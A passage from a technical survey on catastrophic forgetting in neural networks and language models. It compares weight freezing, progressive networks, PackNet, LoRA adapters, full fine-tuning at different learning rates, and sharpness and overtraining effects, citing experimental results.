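Freezing removes entries from both parts, and can change whether the remaining parts reinforce or oppose each other. SI's penalty, for instance, seems to have been strong enough for one open block but not for eight. However, Iordache and colleagues used the same settings at every depth, so better tuning might have prevented some of the changes in the methods' ranking. On the easiest datasets, several methods scored within a point or two of each other, so swaps between them may mean little.

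### Does freezing work only by reducing learning?

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that freezing protects a language model's knowledge of facts only by preventing new learning. If so, it offers no better trade-off than stopping training early. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 factual questions it could already answer and 8,000 it couldn't, then tested it on other facts it had known before the training.

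They repeated the training, letting different parts of the network change. Attention has four sets of weights, called the query, key, value and output projections. The feed-forward modules have "gate and up" weights, which expand the representation, and "down" weights, which compress it again.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on old facts |
|---|---|---|
| Value only | 0.5% | 90.1% |
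| Query only | 0.6% | 90.1% |
| Output projection only | 0.6% | 92.5% |
| Key only | 0.6% | 92.7% |
| All attention | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward down | 8.6% | 91.8% |
| Feed-forward gate and up | 24.2% | 88.3% |
| All feed-forward | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Everything | 94.6% | 78.0% |

Kaplan and colleagues describe retention as falling monotonically as the model learns more new facts. Their results clearly show this trend overall, but there are exceptions. Training all of attention taught the model more new facts than training any single projection, but also preserved the most old ones. Training only the query or only the value weights preserved fewer old facts than training the down weights, which taught the model about 15 times as many new ones. The query-only and value-only models also did worst on the familiar questions in the training set, so they may have been worse at the question format.

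Freezing whole modules did little more in this experiment than stopping unrestricted training at the right time would have, when the two are compared at the same amount of learning. In the unrestricted run, accuracy on old facts peaked at 93% in the first epoch or two (an epoch is one pass through the data), before the model had learned many of the new facts. When only the attention weights were trained, the model ended at almost the same accuracy on old facts and had learned 1% of the new ones. Freezing attention and training all the feed-forward weights gave nearly the same result as training everything.

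But freezing can improve retention without reducing new learning. Aguilar taught Qwen3-1.7B 150 invented facts and measured retention as the lowest score on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives about 25%. The original model scored 57.7%, and full training lowered this to 26.3%. With attention frozen during training, the score was 35.6%. Also freezing about 35% of the feed-forward weights raised it to 42.6% when those weights were chosen at random and to about 51% with the best selection rule. All the trained models learned 98% to 99% of the new facts, so the difference in retention can't be due to reduced learning.

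Differences between the two experiments could explain their conflicting results. Aguilar's model had only 150 facts to learn, so it probably had many ways to store them in the unfrozen weights. Kaplan and colleagues' model had 8,000, and it couldn't learn them in the training given when only attention was trainable. Aguilar also used a learning rate chosen to cause heavy damage, and tested general abilities rather than recall of individual facts.

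Even in Kaplan and colleagues' own setting, the amount a model learns doesn't determine how much it forgets. The model trained with elastic weight consolidation learned 94.8% of the new facts and had 82.6% accuracy on old ones. The model trained with self-distillation, which keeps its outputs close to those of an earlier copy, learned 93.4% and had 90.8% accuracy on old ones. Freezing whole modules protected old knowledge here by limiting new learning, but other methods protected it without doing so.

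Reduced learning is sometimes useful, since a company may want a model to follow instructions better without absorbing facts from the examples. Kaplan and colleagues tested this with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, an instruction-following dataset. Full training raised the share of answers that a judging model preferred from 38.8% to 50.5%, while accuracy on known facts ended at 79.5%. Attention-only training reached a preference score of 47.2% at the same epoch, and its accuracy on known facts ended at 86.0%. Its best preference score was 50.3%, two epochs earlier. Choosing its stopping point separately would therefore have closed most of the preference gap with full training.

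The choice of which module to train doesn't transfer reliably to larger models. In models with 7 to 8 billion weights, training all of attention no longer prevented forgetting, and Kaplan and colleagues had to train only a single projection to get the same protection. Larger attention blocks can evidently learn more of the new facts themselves.

### When freezing most weights beats training them all

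*Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization* (He, Bai and Yang, 2026) compares frozen and full training in a linear model. The weights are divided into a shared part u and a task-specific part q. Frozen training keeps u fixed and changes only q, while full training starts from the old values and changes both. In the main results, q alone has more weights than there are new examples, so either method can fit the new training data exactly. The two methods reach different exact fits and therefore cause different amounts of forgetting.

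Here q₁ and q₂ are the best task-specific weights for the old and new tasks. Freezing causes less forgetting when a weighted sum is smaller than ‖q₁‖². The sum includes the squared distance ‖q₂ − q₁‖², the squared sizes of the shared weights, and terms for noise and for any difference between the tasks' shared parts. Roughly, the distance between q₁ and q₂ has to be small compared with the size of q₁.

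He and colleagues also ask how many weights to leave trainable when the total is fixed. With n₂ new examples, their formula for the number that minimises forgetting can be rearranged as

p₂ = (n₂ + 1) / (1 − √(B/A))

Here A = r‖q₁‖² − ‖q₂ − q₁‖², where r is one minus the ratio of old examples to weights. B combines the size of the new task's shared weights, the mismatch in the shared part, and noise. The formula applies only when A > B > 0. If B is a quarter of A, for example, the best number of trainable weights is about twice the number of new examples. With fewer trainable weights, fitting the examples requires larger changes to them, while training more weights exposes more of the old solution to change. As the tasks become less similar, A shrinks and the best number grows. Once A falls to B, this kind of optimum no longer exists.

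In their experiments with image networks, freezing had a modest benefit. In every comparison they reported, it reduced forgetting by 0.1 to 3.9 points and lowered accuracy on newly learned tasks by 0.3 to 3.4 points. On CIFAR-10, a ten-class photograph dataset, freezing reduced forgetting from 23.3 to 21.1 points and new-task accuracy from 91.8% to 90.4%. Final average accuracy was nearly unchanged, at 75.7% with full training and 76.0% with freezing.

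Their main CIFAR-100 result needs more caution. They report that freezing lowered new-task accuracy by 3.4 points and forgetting by 0.9 points, but raised final average accuracy by 1.1 points. By their own definitions, final accuracy should have fallen, so at least one of these figures must be wrong or come from different runs than the others.

The comparison between similar and dissimilar tasks fits the theory better. Freezing reduced forgetting by 1.6 points when the CIFAR-100 tasks shared some categories, compared with 0.9 when they did not. When He and colleagues corrupted images in a bird-recognition dataset to make its tasks less alike, freezing increased forgetting by about 0.8 points. The differences are small, and each result is an average of only three runs.

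They then varied the number of trainable modules, training more of them when a new task's gradient pointed in a different direction from the previous task's. On CIFAR-10, this raised new-task accuracy to 94.1% and reduced forgetting to 19.5 points, and both results were better than those of either fixed rule.

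## Freezing all old weights and adding new ones

Partial freezing still lets some old weights change, so it can't rule out forgetting. A stricter approach freezes every weight the old tasks use and gives each new task its own weights. The network's outputs on old tasks then stay exactly the same, as long as the network can leave the new weights out when it computes them. Designs of this kind differ mainly in where the new weights come from.

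### Progressive networks

Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Progressive Neural Networks*, made room by enlarging the network. They trained an ordinary network, which they called a column, on one task and froze it. For the next task they added another column with random starting weights, which could also read the frozen column's activity. A layer in the third column, for example, computes

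h₃ = f(W₃x₃ + U₃₁x₁ + U₃₂x₂)

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the activities of the layer below in each column, and f sets negative values to zero. Training changes only W₃, U₃₁ and U₃₂. Connections run only from older columns to newer ones, so later learning can't affect the older columns' outputs.

The price is size. Column k needs one block of weights for itself and one for each of the k − 1 columns before it, so K columns need

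1 + 2 + … + K = K(K + 1)/2

blocks in every layer above the lowest. In the networks that Rusu and colleagues trained on Atari games, the second layer had 12 feature maps per column and 4×4 filters, so a block has 12 × 12 × 16 = 2,304 weights. Four columns need 23,040 weights in that layer, ten times as many as one column. Ten columns would need 126,720, or 55 times as many. In practice they squeezed the old columns' activity through a small extra layer first, which slows this growth but doesn't stop it, because the extra layer still has to read every earlier column.

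The network learned new games about as well as one that could overwrite its old weights. Rusu and colleagues measured learning by the average game score over the whole of training, with a fresh network set to 100. On Atari, an old network with only its output layer retrained scored 41, and one with all its weights fine-tuned scored 133. Networks with two and four columns scored 132 and 141. In a set of 3D mazes, two columns averaged 491 against 235 for full fine-tuning, but the medians were 115 and 112, so a few mazes account for most of that gap. All these figures use the average of the best three of 25 runs.

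Some of the benefit came from size alone. When the frozen column held random weights instead of learned ones, the two-column network still scored 185 on the mazes, though only 96 on Atari. Old features could also hurt performance. The network did worse than a fresh one on two of the 12 Atari games, and results were worst when the new column relied entirely on the frozen visual features and learned none of its own.

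Rusu and colleagues found that each added column used less of its capacity than the one before, and suggested pruning to limit the network's growth.

### PackNet

Mallya and Lazebnik (2017), in *PackNet*, used pruning to make room inside a network of fixed size. They started with VGG-16, an image network trained on the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, and proceeded as follows:

1. Set the smallest 50% or 75% of the weights in each layer to zero.
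2. Retrain the surviving weights on ImageNet to recover the lost accuracy, then freeze them.
3. Train the zeroed weights on the next task, with the frozen weights still taking part in the calculation.
4. Set the smallest 75% of the new task's weights back to zero, retrain the rest, freeze them and move on to the next task.

A stored mask records which weights each task uses. When the network runs an old task, the mask switches off all the weights learned later, which reproduces the old network exactly. The biases and batch-normalisation averages were also frozen after training on ImageNet.

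The table gives error rates with half the weights pruned at the start, averaged over all orders of the three added tasks.

| Task | Output layer only | PackNet | Separate network |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 28.42% | 29.33% | 28.42% |
| Birds | 36.76% | 25.72% | 22.57% |
| Cars | 56.42% | 18.08% | 13.97% |
| Flowers | 20.50% | 10.09% | 8.65% |

Performance on ImageNet drops by 0.91 points when the weights trained on it are pruned, and doesn't drop afterwards. Performance on the new tasks is far better than with a frozen network and a new output layer, but 1.4 to 4.1 points worse than with a separate network for each task.

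Room runs out by a fixed fraction at a time. VGG-16 has about 134 million weights in the layers concerned, and pruning half of them frees 67 million. The next task trains all 67 million but keeps only a quarter, 16.75 million, which leaves 50.25 million. The one after that leaves about 37 million. After n added tasks the number of free weights is

67 million × 0.75ⁿ

At that rate, about 16 million free weights remain after five added tasks and under 4 million after ten. Learning was already worse by the third task. The error on cars was 16.00% when cars came first, 18.34% when they came second and 19.91% when they came third. Mallya and Lazebnik therefore advise adding the hardest task first, which requires knowing the tasks in advance.

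Removing 90% of a new task's weights instead of 75% would leave more weights free for later tasks, about 23 million after ten tasks. But on the cars task, which was added first, removing 90% raised the error to 17.84%, from 15.75% with no pruning.

### Adapters and LoRA

Progressive networks and PackNet are now mainly of historical interest. With large language models, the usual approach is to freeze the whole model and train a small added part, called an adapter. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (Li, Lu and Liu, 2026) describes such methods as standard and counts 71 entries in the adapter library of Hugging Face, a company that distributes open models.

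Early adapters were small extra layers between the frozen ones, and they slowed the model down. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, measured delays of 21% to 30% when GPT-2 medium processed one short text at a time. Their own method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), avoids this and is the best-known adapter today. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W frozen and adds a product of two thin matrices:

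h = Wx + BAx

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, W has 16.8 million weights, while B and A together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B. The product BA is then zero, so the adapted model begins as an exact copy of the old one. Write G for the new-task gradient with respect to W. Full fine-tuning would change W by −ηG. Under plain gradient descent, LoRA's first step changes only B, and the effect on the layer is

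BA = −ηGAᵀA

The factor AᵀA discards every part of the gradient outside the r directions given by A's rows. LoRA therefore resembles partial freezing, but it restricts training to a few directions, and each direction can involve every weight in the matrix. A starts to change on the next step, so the directions can shift during training.

After training, the product BA can be added to the weights W, so the model runs as fast as before. Subtracting BA gives back W, apart from possible rounding error, and anyone who keeps W separately can restore the old model exactly by leaving out the adapter. Full fine-tuning is just as reversible if a copy of the old weights is kept, but adapters take less storage. Hu and colleagues calculated that 100 versions of GPT-3 would take 35 terabytes as full copies, but 354 gigabytes as one model with 100 adapters.

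| Design | Storage for each added task | Room left for later tasks | What a new task can reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive network | A full column and its connections to all earlier ones | A full column every time | Every earlier task |
| PackNet | A mask of one or two bits per weight | A quarter less after each task | Every earlier task |
| Separate LoRA adapters | 35 megabytes for a 350-gigabyte GPT-3 | A fresh adapter every time | The original model only |

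### Forgetting while the adapter is active

Freezing W preserves the old model, but the model in use is W + BA, which can still get worse at the old task. In the two-weight network, W is the pair (1, 0). An adapter that adds (1, 1) solves the new task but moves the sum to (2, 1), where the old-task loss is 0.5, the same as in unrestricted training. Removing the adapter returns the old-task loss to zero but also removes the new skill.

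The damage can be severe in real models. In *HyperRepair*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a LoRA adapter for Qwen2.5-7B to sort voice commands into seven types. With the adapter active, the model's score fell from 39.3 to 0.0 on a maths test, and from 56.1 to 1.8 and 63.8 to 0.0 on two programming tests. Its scores fell by only 4 to 17 points on 12 other tests where it just had to pick an answer, so part of the collapse may be because training on short labels stopped the model from writing longer answers. An adapter trained on a reading-comprehension task did much less harm, with scores of 33.4 on the maths test and 51.8 and 58.8 on the programming tests.

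One response is to restrain the adapter too. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) describes a penalty on changes that matter to the old tasks, which kept performance on those tasks about 4 points higher than plain LoRA did. Stronger penalties made the adapter learn more slowly or learn less.

### Knowing which task applies

Every guarantee in these designs depends on using the right part of the network for each input. A progressive network needs the right column to be selected. PackNet needs the right mask, and it can't run all its tasks at once because a unit's activity changes with the mask. With LoRA, someone has to choose which adapter to turn on, if any.

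That is easy when a company gives each customer a separate adapter. It is much harder in an open-ended conversation, where a single request may need both the old skill and the new one. Mixing tasks also makes LoRA less convenient, because a model with one adapter merged into its weights can't serve inputs meant for another.

Mallya and Lazebnik tried to remove the need for a mask by pruning whole filters instead of single weights, so that old filters never receive input from new ones. They could remove only about 30% of the filters without substantially harming ImageNet accuracy. That left room for one more task, and the error on cars was 34.78%.

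Tang and colleagues left the adapter on and added a small side network that corrects the model's final activations. A gate between 0 and 1 sets the strength of the correction based on the prompt. They trained it to open on general prompts and close on prompts from the adapter's own task. On adapters from tasks left out of its training, the system reached 93.4% of the original models' average general score and kept 99.5% of the adapted models' score on their own tasks.

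The 93.4% figure overstates how much old ability came back, because the side networks learned from labelled examples of general tasks and some scores ended well above the original model's. On the two programming tests, the voice-command model's scores recovered only to 36.0 and 23.2.

### Does LoRA forget less than full fine-tuning?

An active adapter can forget, but there is evidence that it forgets less than ordinary fine-tuning. The best-known evidence comes from Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. They trained Llama-2-7B on programming and on maths, using both question-and-answer examples and billions of words of raw text, and searched for the best learning rate for each method. They measured new learning on short programming problems or school maths problems, and retention as the average score on three tests of common sense and science.

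The table gives each method's best new-task score and a retention score from late in training. The two scores don't always come from the same point in training. LoRA has rank 256 except where marked.

| Training data | New task, full | New task, LoRA | Retention, full | Retention, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, raw text | 26.3% | 22.4% | 54.5% | 61.7% |
| Code, examples | 49.7% | 49.8% | 41.4% | 50.9% (rank 64) |
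| Maths, raw text | 29.3% | 20.3% | 61.3% | 61.6% |
| Maths, examples | 64.2% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 56.7% |

On code, LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning. At rank 256 it also matched full fine-tuning on the programming examples while still forgetting less, so reduced learning can't fully explain the difference. Lower ranks learned less, scoring 41.7% at rank 64 and 35.8% at rank 16 after four passes. On maths, LoRA forgot only slightly less, and Biderman and colleagues judged that full fine-tuning offered the better trade-off.

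Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) got a different result in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They trained a model with 205 million weights on educational web pages, then fine-tuned it on 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of maths text until its loss on unseen maths began to rise. With LoRA, the model learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

This comparison ran each method once, all at a learning rate of 0.00001, which is probably far too low for LoRA. Biderman and colleagues found that LoRA's best learning rates were about ten times those of full fine-tuning, often between 0.00005 and 0.0005. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found a best LoRA rate of about 0.001 for models with 0.6 to 32 billion weights. In *KV-Cache Patching* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 to answer in German, full fine-tuning at 0.00001 behaved like LoRA at about 0.00008.

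Such a low rate would explain why LoRA learned less, but it doesn't obviously explain why LoRA forgot more, since smaller steps normally cause less forgetting. The restriction itself may have done harm, as freezing v did in the two-weight network. This could happen if the few directions LoRA can change matter to the old task. Slow learning may also have led to many more passes over the same text before training stopped. Marek and colleagues didn't test either explanation, but their result shows that a method that learns less doesn't necessarily forget less.

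Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, offer the best reconciliation so far of the conflicting results. They compared the methods over a range of learning rates and at many points during training. When they looked only at the rate at which each method learned most, LoRA forgot less, as Biderman and colleagues had found. But over the full range, for every LoRA result on GPT-2 small, there was a full fine-tuning result that forgot less and learned at least as much. Llama-2-7B trained on maths showed the same pattern. Lowering the learning rate can also make full fine-tuning learn less and forget less, so comparing the methods at only one rate overstates LoRA's advantage.

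This result has two limits. Full fine-tuning came out ahead only when it used the same optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) as the original training. This fits with *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), in which full fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B with a different optimizer forgot more than LoRA did with that same different optimizer. Also, the 7-billion-weight test covered only maths, where Biderman and colleagues had already preferred full fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a lower learning rate would also cancel LoRA's larger advantage on code.

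Tests that compare the methods at equal learning disagree. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) reports that LoRA forgot less even when both methods fitted the new task equally well, although it forgot more at high learning rates. In *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer 27% of the medical questions it had previously got wrong, whichever method was used. Of the questions it had already known, it forgot 46.5% with full fine-tuning and 50.4% with LoRA. *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation* (2025) also found that the two methods forgot similar amounts, and suggests that LoRA helps mainly when the new task is far from what the model already does. That would fit the gap between code and maths in Biderman and colleagues' results. It doesn't fit every case, since a rank-8 adapter in *How to Fine-Tune a Reasoning Model?* (2026) lowered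 a reasoning model's programming scores more than full fine-tuning did.

LoRA's large reductions in forgetting sometimes come with a large loss of learning. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning*, BERT's accuracy fell through forgetting by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA, but its final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA. Average accuracy just after training on each task was roughly 79% with full fine-tuning and 60% with LoRA, estimated by adding three quarters of the forgetting to the final average, because the last of the four tasks had no later training to cause forgetting.

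The clearest recent result in LoRA's favour comes from *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), which describes training CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, to classify satellite photographs. Full fine-tuning reached 97.2% accuracy on the photographs and kept 41.2% of the model's accuracy on CIFAR-100, while LoRA reached 95.2% and kept 86.4%. Lowering the learning rate didn't close the gap, because full fine-tuning kept only 55.0% even at the lowest of the four rates tried. On traffic signs, LoRA kept 67.2% and full fine-tuning kept 7.0%, but LoRA's accuracy on the new task was 14 points lower.

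LoRA usually forgets less than full fine-tuning when each method uses the learning rate that works best on the new task, but for language models, full fine-tuning at a lower rate may provide much of the same benefit. Few experiments can separate the effect of LoRA from that of the learning rate. Li and colleagues reviewed 64 papers that introduced adapter methods. Only seven clearly used separate validation data to choose among at least three learning rates for each method, and only nine repeated the training of both methods and reported how much the results varied.

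## Lowering the learning rate for every weight

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network is the easiest remedy to apply, because we don't have to work out which weights the old task depends on, add new parts, or give the network a label for the current task. How much it helps depends on what we hold constant when comparing a low rate with a high one.

Researchers can compare a low-rate run with a higher-rate run after the same number of steps or at the same new-task loss. After the same number of steps, the weights have usually moved less at the low rate, so the network forgets less but also learns less. The low-rate run needs more steps to reach the same new-task loss, but any reduction in forgetting then can't be due to less learning. In the two-weight example, a lower rate reduced forgetting over ten steps but had no effect on forgetting at equal new-task loss.

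### The same number of steps

By the estimates given earlier, one small step from a minimum of the old-task loss lowers the new-task loss in proportion to η and raises the old-task loss in proportion to η². Halving η therefore halves progress but cuts forgetting to a quarter. *PaLoRA* (2026), which describes a way to scale down the steps of low-rank adapters, treats this trade-off as favorable.

The tradeoff is this favorable only for a single step. Once the run with the lower learning rate has taken twice as many steps to catch up, steady movement in one direction causes as much forgetting as before, and forgetting from random noise falls only by half.

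Sobocińska (2025), in *Stability Gap in Continual Learning*, tested 15 constant learning rates from 0.001 to 1.5, with 20 runs each. A small network learned to recognise handwritten digits upright, then rotated by 80° and then by 160°. All the old images stayed in the training data, so the forgetting studied was a temporary drop in accuracy just after each new rotation was introduced. Higher rates generally made the drop deeper. At 0.005 the drop was small, but final accuracy was slightly lower than at higher rates. At 0.001 there was no visible drop, but the network never reached good accuracy, even though the three lowest rates got 2,500 training steps per task and the others got 500.

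Sobocińska also tested 4,400 configurations of schedules that started each task at a low rate and then raised it. Some looked promising, but a well-chosen constant rate gave the most reliable balance between a small drop and high final accuracy.

### Forgetting and implasticity

It would help to measure the two costs of a learning rate in the same unit. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do this for a learner that receives one observation at a time, updates a limited memory, and predicts what comes next. They compare its predictions with the best possible ones from the full history. The extra error has two parts:

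- Forgetting is useful information about the future that was in the memory before the latest update, but is in neither the updated memory nor the latest observation.
- Implasticity is useful information about the future that is in the latest observation but didn't make it into the updated memory.

Write Uₜ for the memory after observation Oₜ, and F for everything the learner will observe later. In the long run,

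error = I(F; Uₜ₋₁ | Uₜ, Oₜ) + I(F; Oₜ | Uₜ)

Here I(A; B | C) is how much someone who already knows C learns about A from B. The formula assumes that the world keeps changing in a statistically steady way and that each input is independent of the past. Only information about the future counts, so losing a fact that never matters again is not penalized.

Their worked example is a learner tracking a number that drifts over time. At each step the number is multiplied by ρ, which is slightly below 1, and some random noise is added. The closer ρ is to 1, the more slowly the number changes. The learner sees only a noisy reading Y and updates its memory by

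U ← U + η(Y − U)

This is an ordinary gradient step on the loss ½(Y − U)². The example depends on the memory having limited precision. With unlimited precision, one could compute the old memory exactly from the new memory and the latest reading, so forgetting would be zero at any learning rate.

The learner in effect averages roughly the last 1/η readings. A low rate therefore keeps old readings influential but gives each new one little weight. Raising the rate reduces implasticity and increases forgetting, although both trends reverse slightly as η approaches 1.

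The best rate is lower when the world changes more slowly, because old readings stay relevant for longer and averaging over more of them helps. When the readings have a noise level of 0.5, the best rate falls from about 0.59 for ρ = 0.9 to 0.47 for ρ = 0.95 and 0.25 for ρ = 0.99. Kumar and colleagues prove that in this example the best rate doesn't depend on how much the memory can hold.

These comparisons are at a fixed number of steps, because each reading arrives once and causes one update. The learner can't make up for a low rate by revisiting earlier readings. Kumar and colleagues also assume that the learner makes perfect use of whatever its memory contains, which leaves out the practical difficulties of training a deep network.

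### Alternating between two tasks

Skriloff (2026), in *Dimensionless Controls of Plasticity Under Alternating Tasks*, studied the speed of change in an actual network with ten hidden layers of 40 units. The network gave a yes-or-no answer to each of 128 possible inputs, and training switched between two sets of correct answers every T steps. The disagreement r is the fraction of inputs on which the two sets differ. Skriloff calls the product ηT the "reach" because it roughly measures how far the weights can move before the next switch.

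Skriloff converts the loss on each task into a score a = e^(−loss), which is 1 for perfect performance. Once training has settled into a repeating cycle, the first task's score falls during the second task's turn by at most about

a_min(e^(rηTM) − 1)

where a_min is the score at its lowest point in the cycle and M depends on the size of the gradients. When the exponent is small, this limit is proportional to r times the reach. Halving the learning rate then halves the limit if T stays the same, but has no effect if T doubles to compensate. The proof assumes that the first task's score falls throughout the second task's turn, which held in 97.5% of the turns checked. M is hard to estimate tightly, so the formula is more useful for how forgetting scales than for predicting its size.

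Skriloff did 9,720 training runs across six learning rates, six switching periods and 27 pairs of answer sets. Disagreement explained about 50% of the variation in forgetting (on a log scale), the learning rate 22% and the switching period 13%.

The learning rate had far less effect on how close the network came to mastering both tasks. Disagreement between the tasks explained 94% of the variation in this outcome, and the rate and period together explained about 0.5%. The network had no marker showing which task it was on, so it couldn't give both answers to the same input. Skriloff proves that its average distance from perfect scores on both tasks can't go below √2(1 − 2^(−r)), where r is the share of answers on which the tasks disagree. When they disagree on half, this minimum is 0.41 at any learning rate.

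The best reach fell roughly as r^(−1.18) as the tasks disagreed more. Skriloff suggests setting ηT to about 1/r as a rule of thumb, but at high disagreement this gives at least 1, while the best measured reach was between 0.005 and 0.02. The inverse relationship may still be useful, but anyone using it would have to find the constant for their own network.

### The same new-task loss

If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, a lower rate would have no benefit once the network had trained long enough to catch up. Marek and colleagues tested this with language models of 6 million weights. They pretrained the models on English until the loss reached 3.2 nats, equivalent to giving the correct next token a probability of about 4%. They then trained the models on Spanish at different learning rates, stopping each run at the same Spanish loss.

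Lower rates did cause less forgetting of English, so at high rates the product alone doesn't determine how much is forgotten. But the benefit shrank as the rate fell, and the number of steps needed grew in inverse proportion. If one rate needs 1,000 steps, a tenth of that rate needs about 10,000. At the batch size Marek and colleagues used, that means processing about 655 million tokens instead of 66 million. At low enough rates, training approaches a smooth path through the weights, and smaller steps follow the same path more slowly. Marek and colleagues could avoid most of this extra training by mixing old text into the new training, which allowed a high rate with little forgetting.

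A theoretical result has a similar pattern. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) derives an upper limit on average forgetting for convex losses. With N steps per task at a constant learning rate η, one term in the limit grows with η²N and another with ηN. If we lower η and raise N to keep ηN fixed, the first term shrinks in proportion to η and the second stays the same, so each further halving of η lowers the limit by less. Language models don't have convex losses, so the parallel is only suggestive.

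### Why large steps cause more drift

Rofin and colleagues looked for the cause in larger models. They fine-tuned OLMo 1, OLMo 2, Hubble and Gemma 3, each with about a billion weights, on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations with an assistant. They held the learning rate constant after a short warm-up and measured old abilities by average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests of science and common sense. They found that higher rates cause more forgetting at the same training loss.

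This comparison matches models by their loss on the training examples. Two models with the same training loss may perform differently on new conversations, so the experiment doesn't show that the low-rate models were equally good assistants.

Higher rates also caused more representation drift at the same training loss. Representation drift is change in the internal activations a model produces for the same input. Rofin and colleagues measured it as the average angle between a layer's main directions of activity before and after fine-tuning. In Gemma 3, this angle correlated almost perfectly with a separate measure of drift based on sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into simpler features.

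Much of the difference between rates appeared early in training, so they examined the first 100 steps. For each step, they moved the weights only part of the way from their old values to their new ones and recorded the loss and the drift at each point. Their explanation goes as follows:

1. Drift grows roughly in proportion to the distance moved within a step.
2. The loss falls quickly at first, then more slowly, and may start to rise again if the step is too long.
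3. A long step therefore causes more drift for each unit of loss it removes.
4. Over many steps, the extra drift adds up, so a high-rate run has drifted further by the time it reaches a given loss.

For example, suppose that moving the weights a distance s lowers the loss from ½ to ½(1 − s)² and causes drift of s. A step of 0.2 lowers the loss by 0.18, so it causes about 1.1 units of drift per unit of loss reduction. A step of 1 lowers the loss by 0.5, so it causes 2 units of drift per unit of loss reduction.

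But the final point doesn't follow from the others. Five steps of 0.2 along the same line end in the same place as one step of 1, with the same loss and drift, as happens in the two-weight network. Small steps do better only if the best direction changes along the way, so that a small-step run can turn while a large step continues in the old direction. Such a change seems likely in a network with a billion weights, and the drift measured over whole runs is consistent with it, but the part-way measurements alone don't establish it.

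The early steps may also matter because the training loss is still high, so the same learning rate can cause more forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) derives an upper limit on forgetting per step that is proportional to the learning rate times the square root of the current training loss.

In Rofin and colleagues' small diagonal network, which had 100 effective weights, large steps erased more of the old task than small ones. The old and new tasks each used a little under half of the weights and shared about half of those. There were fewer training examples than weights, so many settings of the weights fitted the new data exactly, and the step size affected which one training reached.

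This can happen because each effective weight is a product, w = uv. The gradient for u is v times the gradient for w, so how fast w changes depends on the current sizes of u and v. Earlier theory on these networks suggests that large steps have a similar effect to starting from smaller weights. The new data don't require the weights that only the old task used. Those weights survive mainly because they were present when training on the new data began, and large steps weaken the influence of that starting point.

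### Sharpness sets what counts as a low rate

Whether a learning rate is high or low depends on the sharpness of the loss, usually measured by λ_max, the largest curvature in any direction. For a loss of ½λw², one gradient step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηλ)w. If ηλ is more than 2, the weight overshoots the minimum and lands further away than it started. A rate of 0.01 is therefore stable only if the sharpness is below 200.

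In many networks trained at a constant rate, sharpness rises until it reaches about 2/η and then hovers there, which is called the edge of stability. If training continues at a tenth of the rate, the ceiling is ten times higher and the network can move into sharper regions. Language models may not follow this exactly, because they train on random batches with optimizers that adjust the step for each weight. The learning rate limit of 2/λ_max isn't strict either. According to *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026), the loss may not start to rise until the learning rate reaches 40/λ_max.

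Rofin and colleagues found that starting from a sharper model had much the same effect as raising the fine-tuning rate. When they kept the rate fixed and started from later, sharper versions of a model, each step caused more drift and was more likely to overshoot. A rate that is safe for one version of a model may therefore be too high for a later one.

### Catastrophic overtraining

This could explain a surprising result in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025). Springer, Goyal and colleagues fine-tuned versions of OLMo-1B saved at different points in pretraining. The version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion before fine-tuning, but after fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH it was up to 3% worse at following instructions and about 2% worse on a science test. They call this catastrophic overtraining, and didn't see it in a 7-billion-weight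 OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

Springer and colleagues chose the best fine-tuning rate for each version in that comparison, so neither the learning rate nor the new-task result was equal. They then ran controlled tests on models with 15 to 90 million weights. At a fixed fine-tuning rate, models with longer pretraining forgot more, and the increase was steeper at higher rates. Adding random noise to the weights also harmed the longer-trained models more, so they were more fragile in general.

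A lower fine-tuning learning rate reduced the damage but often left the model worse at the new task. Whether longer pretraining helps therefore depends on how quickly the best fine-tuning rate falls as pretraining goes on. Performance on both the old and new tasks can keep improving if that rate falls fast enough, but eventually gets worse if it stays the same.

Springer and colleagues also give a simple linear model in which overtraining happens. During pretraining, the model learns features one at a time, starting with the largest. Suppose the next feature should have strength p for the old task but f for the new one. If pretraining stops before the model learns this feature, its strength stays at zero during fine-tuning, which adds p² to the old-task loss. If the model does learn it, fine-tuning changes its strength from p to f, which adds (f − p)² instead. Learning the feature therefore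 makes the fine-tuned model worse at the old task whenever f is more than twice p. With p = 1 and f = 3, the feature adds 4 to the old-task loss instead of 1.

### Learning-rate decay in pretraining

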